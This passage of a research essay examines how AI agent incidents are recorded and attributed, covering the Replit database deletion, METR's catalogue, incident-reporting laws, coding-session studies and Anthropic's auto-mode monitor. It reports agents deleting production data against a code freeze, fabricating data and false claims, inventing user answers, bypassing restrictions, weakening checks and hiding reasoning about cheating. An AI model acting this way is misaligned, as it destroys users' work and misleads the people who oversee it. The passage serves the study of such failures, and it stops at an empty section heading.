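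Atherton and McGregor define a failure as a system doing something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". An action can meet one of these standards and violate the other. In variant A, the agent's search returned only one match, so it acted reasonably but contrary to the task the user intended. In variant D, the user may have meant that database, in which case the agent did the intended task but defied reasonable expectations by ignoring the note. Both are failures under this definition, as are variants B and C. This breadth suits an archive meant to miss as little as possible, but it means that a count of "failures" includes honest misreadings and operator errors.

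The guide limits incident descriptions to about 500 characters and says editors should usually omit "the editor's interpretation of intent." It also excludes speculative motives. This is sensible, since an editor working from a few news stories has no good way to learn what an agent was trying to do. But a researcher who reads only the descriptions can't treat the absence of a stated motive as evidence that the motive was innocent.

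### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which relied on social media posts by the agent's user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was spending 12 days building an app by giving the agent plain-language instructions. He had reportedly told it more than once to change nothing, whereas nobody is known to have told the agent at PocketOS to leave production alone.

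The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July and lists five press reports. Its editors wrote that the agent reportedly deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. They added that it reportedly produced fake data and test results, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery.

The wording of the freeze differs from one account to the next:

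| Account | What the agent had reportedly been told |
|---|---|
| Lemkin's posts, as quoted by Fortune | There was a "code and action freeze" |
| The Register, in a report attached to the incident | Not to change any code without permission |
| AI Incident Database | Not to make changes |
| OECD | Not to alter code |

A literal reader of the OECD's version could argue that deleting a database does not alter code, but Lemkin's own phrase rules out that argument. A reasonable agent would have stopped under any of the four versions. However, someone who had only the OECD's summary might classify the instruction as unclear when Lemkin's actual words were clear.

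Much of the evidence that the agent knowingly broke the freeze comes from the agent's own statements. A press report attached to the AI Incident Database entry describes screenshots in which it told Lemkin, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." Like the PocketOS agent's apology, this is poor evidence of why the agent acted. It is slightly better evidence that the instruction existed, though Lemkin may have repeated it when he asked for an explanation. Replit's chief executive also apologized, which supports the claim that the deletion happened but not any particular account of its cause.

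Replit is a stronger candidate for variant D than PocketOS. But the project ran for days, so the software might have dropped the freeze instruction from the model's context, as happened with the assistant that deleted its user's emails. This is less likely because Lemkin repeated the instruction. The agent might also have expected its command to be harmless. The public record doesn't rule out either possibility.

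The classifications attached to the incident don't reflect the freeze. The language model that applies MIT's taxonomy assigned "AI" as the cause, "unintentional" as the intent and lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk. It would probably have assigned the same labels if Lemkin had never mentioned a freeze. The editors also point readers to a "similar" incident from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The losses are alike, but the reported cause was a disregarded instruction in Lemkin's case and a misunderstanding in the Gemini case.

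### Reasons written by a machine

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories and classifies them automatically. Each entry has a machine-written summary and explanation of why the event was labelled an incident or a hazard. The OECD states that this material does not represent its official views.

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse" and mentions "permanent data loss". Neither phrase fits the other accounts well. None of them accuses Lemkin of misusing the agent, and the AI Incident Database refers to a delayed recovery, which implies that a recovery took place. The OECD summary also states as fact that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". The AI Incident Database's editors, following their rules, mentioned the fake data but not its purpose.

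The OECD's definition of an AI incident, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. An automated classifier using this definition can be imprecise about which of the three led to the harm, because the event gets the same label in each case.

This matters more when the fault lies with people. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* concerns cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The machine-written reason cites the models' "malfunction" and adds in brackets that misconfigured test environments caused it. Setting up a test environment is an operator's job. A researcher who searched the monitor for "malfunction" to count faulty agents would include this case along with Replit. The monitor's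 other fields would not help to separate the two, because they cover matters such as the industry, the type of harm and the system's task, but not the instruction or the configuration.

### A catalogue of clear cases

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has compiled a catalogue with a very different entry rule. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* does not require harm. An incident qualifies if the agent deliberately took steps that were "clearly against the user's intention". METR had found 44 by mid-2026, from three sources:

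| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | A language model searched for incidents, and METR kept those with enough detail |
| Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened during real use. None came from the press, so Replit and PocketOS are presumably not among them. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the 18 evaluation cases because their effects stayed inside a test. The two collections can therefore overlap very little, even though both list incidents in which agents did things people didn't want.

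METR scores each incident on two scales. The first, overreach, measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources that were off limits. This is narrower than the sense of "overreach" used for PocketOS, which does not require the agent to know it was exceeding its scope. The second, deception, measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to the user.

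Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks overreach by how hard a human would have found it to do the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model presumably ranked some of its own conduct. Any resulting bias is limited, because the model only ranks incidents within a tier.

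Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

The word "clearly" keeps honest misreadings out of the catalogue, so the catalogue is good evidence that agents sometimes act against instructions they have understood. But it can't show what share of unwanted actions are deliberate, because it leaves out honest mistakes and unclear cases. Suppose a company reviews 200 unwanted actions by its agents and finds that 30 were clearly deliberate, 120 were clearly honest mistakes, and 50 could be either. A catalogue with METR's rule would list only the first 30, but the number of deliberate actions could be anything from 30 to 80, or 15% to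 40% of the total.

The rule also makes some kinds of misconduct easier to record than others. An agent that writes down a plan to get round a restriction, or lies about having done so, leaves clear evidence. An agent that picks the more convenient reading of a vague request may be just as willing to ignore the user's wishes, but a reviewer who saw only the request and the action would have to call the case unclear.

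The catalogue also omits some clear cases. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, and included only the most interesting. It warns that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them private. Nearly half of the entries come from Anthropic's documents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than its competitors do.

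### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an agent destroyed a hospital's records, the incident would meet this definition whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or disobeyed them.

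The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. *Article 73*, which has a listed start date of 2 August 2026, applies to providers of high-risk systems. These include systems used for hiring and credit scoring, but not usually ordinary coding agents. A separate article requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the European Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is useful when a provider has to report before it knows who was at fault.

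The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists "unexpected behaviors" as something that may count as an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. A deletion may be unexpected to the user but not to the operator who wrote the rules, so anyone applying this phrase also has to specify whose expectations count. The Commission also wants its approach to align with the OECD's monitor. The Replit entry there shows that an event can qualify without anyone having settled its cause.

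California's SB 53, which is in force, and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models and set a much higher threshold. New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version aligned several of New York's definitions with California's.

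An earlier version of RAISE came much closer to a test of whether an action was unintended. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, a safety incident included one of these models acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, so this version would not have covered the loss of a small company's database.

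The phrase "other than at the request of a user" would have been hard to apply even in a large case. Someone who asks an agent to repair a credential does not request each file search and command. If the phrase covers every step the user did not specifically request, agents act that way constantly. If it covers only actions outside the overall task, the PocketOS deletion would not qualify, because it was part of the work the user had requested.

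The final law no longer contains the phrase. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the whole article and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model evading the control of its developer or user.
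3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 begins its list with the same item on model weights. Of the four kinds of incident, only the last depends mainly on how the model behaved rather than on the harm it did. It covers only deception of the developer, whereas the earlier text referred to the user's request. An agent that lied to its user about a deletion, as Replit's reportedly did, would not meet it however large the loss. New York's definitions do not explain "loss of control" either, so it is unclear whether a fatal misreading of an instruction would count.

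| Law | Main trigger | Deadline | Does the agent's reason for acting matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm of listed kinds | "Without undue delay" for general-purpose models with systemic risk | No |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Mainly in cases of deception |
| RAISE, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Mainly in cases of deception |

In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this standard among the differences from California. Under it, a developer that is slow to notice an incident has longer to report it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least a week passed before OpenAI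 realized its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

New York's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to include the prompt or the logs. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so most developers will file before they know the cause. They may amend the report later but don't have to. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2028 the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them.

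The EU may ask for more. According to Ezell and colleagues, writing in 2025, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models committed signatories to report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, and to include a root cause analysis. At the time, the EU had not explained how to conduct that analysis or what information it should use.

### The records needed to settle a cause

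Ezell and colleagues list the records that investigators need and the kinds of cause each can reveal. The user's prompt helps identify contextual causes, such as vague instructions. The model's reasoning text and the record of its actions help identify causes in all three of their categories (contextual, system and cognitive). A company that saved only the prompt could therefore show that an instruction was unclear, but not whether the agent had noticed.

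Four of these records would answer most of the open questions about Replit. The public entries contain very little of them.

| Record | What it would show about Replit | In the two Replit entries | In METR's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | The exact words of the freeze | Paraphrases | In transcripts of METR's own evaluations; otherwise only what a company published |
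| Permissions | Whether the agent had ordinary access to production or had to get round a barrier | None | Only where a transcript or company document describes them |
| Activity log | Whether the freeze was still in the model's context, and what the agent had seen | None, apart from its later statements in attached press reports | In transcripts of METR's own evaluations; otherwise only what a company published |
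| Reasoning text | Whether the agent considered the freeze before it acted | None | Only where a transcript or company document includes it |

An appendix to METR's Frontier Risk Report contains the transcripts of METR's own evaluations and links to public material on the other incidents. METR notes that this material often contains very little information, which makes those incidents harder to grade and interpret.

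Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether the agent got access to each tool through credentials supplied by a user or developer, or by creating its own account. They also want a record of the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. At PocketOS, these records would have shown where the token came from and that the volume held production data. Users often have some of this information, so developers could ask for it when a user reports a problem.

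Reasoning text is the most direct evidence of whether an agent noticed a warning, but it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide such behaviour. An investigator can trust reasoning that mentions the freeze and dismisses it more than reasoning that never mentions it, because the model may have considered the freeze without writing that down.

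Companies have good reasons not to publish all this, since prompts and logs can contain customers' personal data and system documentation can contain trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who request it. Investigators can get the complete log only if it still exists. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that year under which the companies stored nothing by default.

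On 28 July 2026, METR called for still more access in a proposal for outside investigations, listed in its *Updates* as *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, run the models involved in similar situations and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators can learn from a log that an agent read the freeze and carried on, but they would need this wider access to find out whether its training had rewarded it for doing so.

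## Causes coded from real coding sessions

Incident reports describe losses that someone thought worth publicizing. Logs of ordinary coding sessions also include small failures, and they preserve the developer's exact words, which the public entries on Replit lack. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, first released in May 2026) sorts thousands of these failures by cause, and one of the causes is an underspecified instruction. The study comes closer than any incident database to counting how often unclear instructions cause failures.

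Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" for any breakdown between a developer and an agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. This covers much more than faults in what the agent pursues or is willing to do. In one of their cases, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues count this as misalignment, although the agent's guess was fairly natural. Their word for a single breakdown, "episode", is less misleading.

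### Finding the episodes

The 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 public code repositories. Developers published 14,789 of them using SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files. The other 5,785 come from an early release of a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

The language model GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only next to a request in the third. It wrote a short account of each breakdown and attached quotations from the conversation. It was instructed to record only breakdowns that the developer had visibly objected to, but many of its 29,896 records did not qualify. Tang and colleagues read 100 records, listed the typical errors, and had the model check every record against its own quotations. This second pass kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%.

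Two people then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, and the average score was 1.77 out of 2. Without the list of typical errors, the second pass kept more records, but 27 of the 30 extra records the researchers sampled were false.

Tang and colleagues attribute 42% of the 13,778 discarded records to the model applying its own view of good behaviour instead of the developer's. In about 2,060 records, the model criticized the agent for doing something unrequested, but the developer had not complained. In nearly 590, it criticized how the agent worked, for instance by saying that the agent should have asked first, when the developer had expressed no such preference. Most of the other discarded records relied on things the log could not show. For example, the model often claimed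 that an agent had not done the work, when the agent's commands and file changes may not have appeared in the chat.

Discarding these records was right for a study of what developers wanted, since a developer who says nothing about an extra file may be glad to have it. But under the reasonable-agent standard, an agent that guesses between two matching databases can fail even if it picks the right one and nobody complains. The study would leave that case out, so its figures can't show how often agents should have asked for clarification.

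### What the causes mean

GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode's form, cause, severity and resolution. The table shows the share of episodes with each cause, first for all sessions and then separately for agents built into a code editor and agents run from a command line.

| Cause | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot be determined | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
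| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Acting before checking the state of the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Doing more than the request covered | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Losing earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default habits overriding a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

An episode could have two causes, and 6% did, so each column adds up to more than 100% and adding two rows would count some episodes twice. The exception is "Cannot be determined", which the model could not combine with another cause. Among the episodes with a determined cause, underspecified instructions contributed to 21.0% and failures to follow a clear instruction to 49.9%. These shares would apply to all episodes only if the undetermined ones had the same mix of causes. That is unlikely, because the model failed to find a cause in about half of the episodes involving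 faulty code or a false report of success, a much larger share than in other episodes.

The 15.36% is a share of all kinds of failure, including broken code. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and 44.10% of those misreadings were attributed to an underspecified instruction. In one of the others, a developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape" and the agent changed the slide's format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The model labeled the cause as the agent doing more than the request covered, since a question about a slide is not an order to change it.

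"Failure to follow a clear instruction" is a leftover category that includes mistakes as well as disobedience. The model was supposed to use it when an instruction was clear and none of the more specific causes explained the failure. In the database example, an agent that typed the wrong name (variant C) would get this label, and so would an agent that understood a code freeze and knowingly broke it. The 36.49% is therefore not an estimate of misalignment in the narrow sense.

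Variant D, in which the agent ignored a note, doesn't clearly fit any category in the scheme, because the note was not an instruction from the developer. Variant B doesn't clearly fit either, because the scheme has no category for operator error. An underspecified instruction is the only listed cause that comes from a person, so the study can't show how often people set tasks up wrongly in other ways.

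### Editors and command lines

Failures to follow a clear instruction are less frequent per message at the command line than in editors, although they make up a much larger share of command-line episodes. The larger share therefore doesn't show that command-line agents are less obedient. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages in editors and 5.1 at the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 4.0 failures to follow a clear instruction per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 at the command line. For underspecified instructions, the figures are 2.3 and 0.6.

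Even these rates do not show which agents are better. Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work at the command line, so one message may set off many more actions. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Tang and colleagues found differences in the same direction when they compared editor and command-line sessions within the SpecStory data alone, so combining two collections does not fully explain the pattern.

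Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, while violations of explicit constraints and agents' false reports about their own work both grew as a share of episodes. Because the overall rate fell, these two kinds of episode may still have become less common per message.

### Eleven episodes that were hard to reverse

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected systems outside the project. In most of the 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work.

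The model got severity right less often than any other label, matching the researchers' agreed label in 64% of a sample of 100 episodes. Tang and colleagues also ran 500 sessions through a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and both models rated fewer than 2% of episodes as hard to reverse. This supports the finding that such episodes are rare in these logs, but 2% is almost 30 times 0.07%, so the exact count of 11 deserves little weight.

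The logs may also miss the worst cases. A developer whose production database has just disappeared may stop messaging the agent and call the hosting company, and may not want to publish the session afterwards.

### How far to trust the cause labels

Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 episodes, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each episode. The table shows how often they agreed before the discussion and how often the model matched the final labels.

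| Label | Researchers agreed with each other | Model matched the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the breakdown | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity | 71% | 64% |
| Whether the log shows a resolution | 92% | 96% |

The researchers agreed least on cause. With only 100 episodes, the model's true accuracy on cause could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 80%. The test was somewhat strict. It required an exact match, so two people who shared one label but differed on a second counted as disagreeing.

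These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance agreement. Tang and colleagues avoided Cohen's kappa, which makes that correction, because it can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. That is a good reason to avoid it for the resolution label, since about 91% of episodes have no visible resolution, but a weaker one for cause, where the most common label covers little more than a third of episodes.

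The cause labels also depend on the model and the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on the cause in only 60% of the episodes that both labelled. When GPT-5.4 labelled each aspect of an episode in a separate prompt instead of all at once, its new cause labels matched its earlier ones 61% of the time.

One of the 11 serious episodes shows why cause is hard to label. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, the agent made another change that would have deleted the user accounts again. The model labelled the episode a failure to follow a clear instruction. That label fits the second change, but the first may have resulted from an underspecified request or a technical mistake. None of the quotations contains an instruction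 from before the first loss, and the model's own description refers to a constraint that "should have been inferred" once the data loss was visible.

The 15.36% figure is too low if the model mistakes unclear instructions for clear ones more often than it makes the opposite error, and too high if the opposite error is more common. Labelling more sessions with the same model would not fix either problem.

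### What a complaint shows about intent

A complaint is good evidence of what a developer wants when they complain, but it doesn't show that they wanted the same thing when they made the request, or that the agent could have known what they wanted.

| | Developer complains | Developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Action was unwanted from the start | The log shows the problem | A silent repair, an abandoned session or an action nobody noticed |
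| Action was acceptable at the start | The developer changed their mind | The work went as intended |

By September 2026, SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match to saved code, developers deleted about 30% of the agents' code before saving their work. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers checked, the code did not reappear in any form. A deletion does not prove that the agent misread anything, since the developer may only have been trying out an idea. But developers clearly reject a lot of agents' work without saying so in the chat.

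A session that a developer abandons completely may leave no record, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the developer saves some of the work. Baumann and colleagues gave the sessions they had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6.

Changes of mind produce the opposite error. Baumann and colleagues' category of "correction" includes both "I said X not Y" and "actually, let's do X instead". The first suggests that the agent misread the request, while the second may mean only that the developer had a new idea. They also label the developer a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. But this label describes the developer's main pattern in a session. Someone who changed their mind once and otherwise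 made precise corrections would count as an "expert nitpicker", so these figures probably understate how many sessions contain a change of mind.

Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction when they see what an agent has produced, but none of their eight reasons for discarding a record is a change of mind. Changes of mind are more likely to inflate the count of underspecified instructions than the count of broken constraints. A reader can check whether an agent broke an explicit constraint by looking for the constraint in an earlier message, but when the agent has supposedly misread an unclear request, the main evidence of what the developer intended is often the later complaint.

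Some complaints are better evidence than others of what the user originally wanted. In one SWE-chat session, a developer asked the agent to update a README file, interrupted it when it began running installation commands, and then repeated the original request word for word, so they had plainly not changed their mind. But a user who says "I wanted to keep the backups" after an agent has deleted them may have wanted this all along, or may not have thought about the backups until then.

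The number of complaints also depends on what counts as one. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of their messages, whereas Tang and colleagues found only 5.1 episodes per 100 messages at the command line. The two studies overlap in their data, but SWE-chat counts every message saying that something is still broken, while Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns that materially held the developer up, and can combine several complaints into one episode. The 46% is also approximate, because the model that labelled the messages matched human judgements of whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time.

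People can object only to what they see. Presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of Claude Code's steps, but 14.7% of its last steps before a developer interrupted. Many sessions offer few such chances to object. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found that developers sent few messages, each of which started a long run of automatic steps. The sessions averaged nearly 60 calls to a language model. As agents do more between messages, a low rate of complaints becomes weaker evidence that users approve of the agents' actions.

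### Judging agents without waiting for a complaint

Researchers can judge the agent's conduct directly instead of relying on complaints. Transluce, an AI research lab, did this for 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It used one model to find agents that overstated their success or weakened a check on their work without permission, and a second model to challenge each finding the first had rated severe. Severe overstatement of success appeared in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, and severe weakening of checks in 1.9%.

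Transluce's rules consider whether the user authorized the action and whether the agent made an honest mistake, which a count of complaints does not establish. A user who knowingly approves skipping a check has authorized it, but one who says "just get it done" has not. A case does not count as severe if the agent seems to have believed something false. Transluce's figures are therefore closer to measuring misalignment in the narrow sense than Tang and colleagues' 36.49%, though a share of sessions cannot be compared directly with a share of episodes.

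In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies, so the agent invented answers and saved them as a list of the user's decisions. The user noticed only when reading the list, and asked where the answers had come from. Filling the gaps would have been mere guessing if the agent had disclosed it, but recording the guesses as the user's own decisions created false evidence of what the user intended.

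Direct judgement also has limits. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules that agents could break. Some users saw an agent override a protection and then asked for further changes, which may have been tacit consent. Others withdrew their complaints. Transluce could not always tell from a transcript whether the agent's action was unwanted or merely convenient.

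### What developers find in their own use

AI companies also monitor agents that their own staff use. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), an unreleased model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but followed a benchmark's instructions to publish them and bypassed a restriction to do so. The instructions conflicted, but the order to keep the results internal was clear, so ambiguity does little to excuse the model's action.

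Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted. A misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not then seeing in practice. This definition of misalignment is narrow, because Anthropic would normally call an agent overeager if it knowingly used a credential meant for another task, even though its willingness to do so is a fault.

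Several cases adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log began with a vague request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else. Under Tang and colleagues' scheme, the cause of both would probably be underspecified instructions. Anthropic describes a branch deletion in its log as the result of "a misinterpreted instruction" but still classes it as overeager. Both descriptions are fair because the request was vague and the agent did not check before doing something destructive.

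Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to prevent such actions without asking the user to approve every step. A second model checks whether the user has authorized each risky action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it should block. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

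In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not obviously agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* quotes Anthropic's warning that risky actions may still get through "if user intent is ambiguous". The 52 cases don't show how often agents overreach, because Anthropic did not say how many sessions they came from.

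According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default since 14 August 2026. Users had been approving 93% of permission requests, many probably without much thought, but each refusal recorded something a user did not want. Logs from auto mode will contain fewer refusals even if agents behave as before.

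## Experiments that vary only the clarity of the instruction

Researchers can test what an agent would have done with a clearer request by giving it the same task in several wordings. A log of a real session records only what the agent did with the wording the developer used. If nothing else changes between runs, any difference in what the agent does must come from the wording or from chance. ToolEmu (2023), an early example, studied underspecified requests in a sandbox where a language model imitated the tools. More recent experiments let agents act on real files and services inside closed test environments.

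### One task in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues, who blamed the wording of the instruction for the PocketOS deletion, released a test set called UnderSpecBench in July 2026. It contains 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It changes in three respects:

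- Clarity of intent has four levels, depending on how plainly the instruction says what to do.
- Certainty of target has four levels, from a named object to one the agent has to guess.
- Reach of the damage has two levels, depending on whether the wording points to a narrow operation or to a broad or irreversible one.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family and 2,208 prompts in total. For example, the clearest version of the database instruction might be "Delete the database orders_test_2024 on the staging server", and the vaguest might be "Sort out the old one". A cue about damage might be a remark that other teams use the same server.

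A program scores each run by inspecting what the agent changed. In a safe success, the agent does the intended thing and nothing more. Wrong target means the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. Overscope means the effects went beyond the task's boundary, as when an agent deletes the right database and also its backups. A run can have both faults, and Ji and colleagues call a run with either one an overstep.

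The experiments tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that executes a model's commands and returns the results. All runs were fully autonomous, with nobody approving commands.

### Naming the target matters most

The table shows how the results changed between the clearest and vaguest levels, as shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

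| What varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, named to vague | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent, clear to vague | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Reach, small to large | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

An agent can often work out what a vague verb means if only one object fits, but a clear verb doesn't help it choose among several objects that fit.

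The last row is the most worrying. A reasonable agent is more likely to ask first when more could be lost, but these agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage looked limited and 64.0% when it looked extensive. Reach had only two levels, so the difference in wording may have been too slight to matter much. Still, none of the five combinations of model and harness became much more cautious.

Ji and colleagues' headline result is that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this range also covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, and a different system looks safest.

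| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of acted runs | Overstepped, of all runs | Asked a question, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 56.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 67.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

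DeepSeek-v4 ties for the best result among the runs in which it acted, but it is clearly the worst across all runs because it almost never stopped to ask. Someone who gives an agent many vague instructions will care about the result across all runs.

By Ji and colleagues' definitions, every run is a safe success, an overstep or an "under-completion", in which the agent did none of the things the program checks for. The three rates should therefore add up to 100%, but the published ones add up to between 115% and 121%. The under-completion rate probably also includes runs in which the agent did something else and left the intended job undone. The figures in the table are consistent with one another.

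### How much of the overreach an unclear target explains

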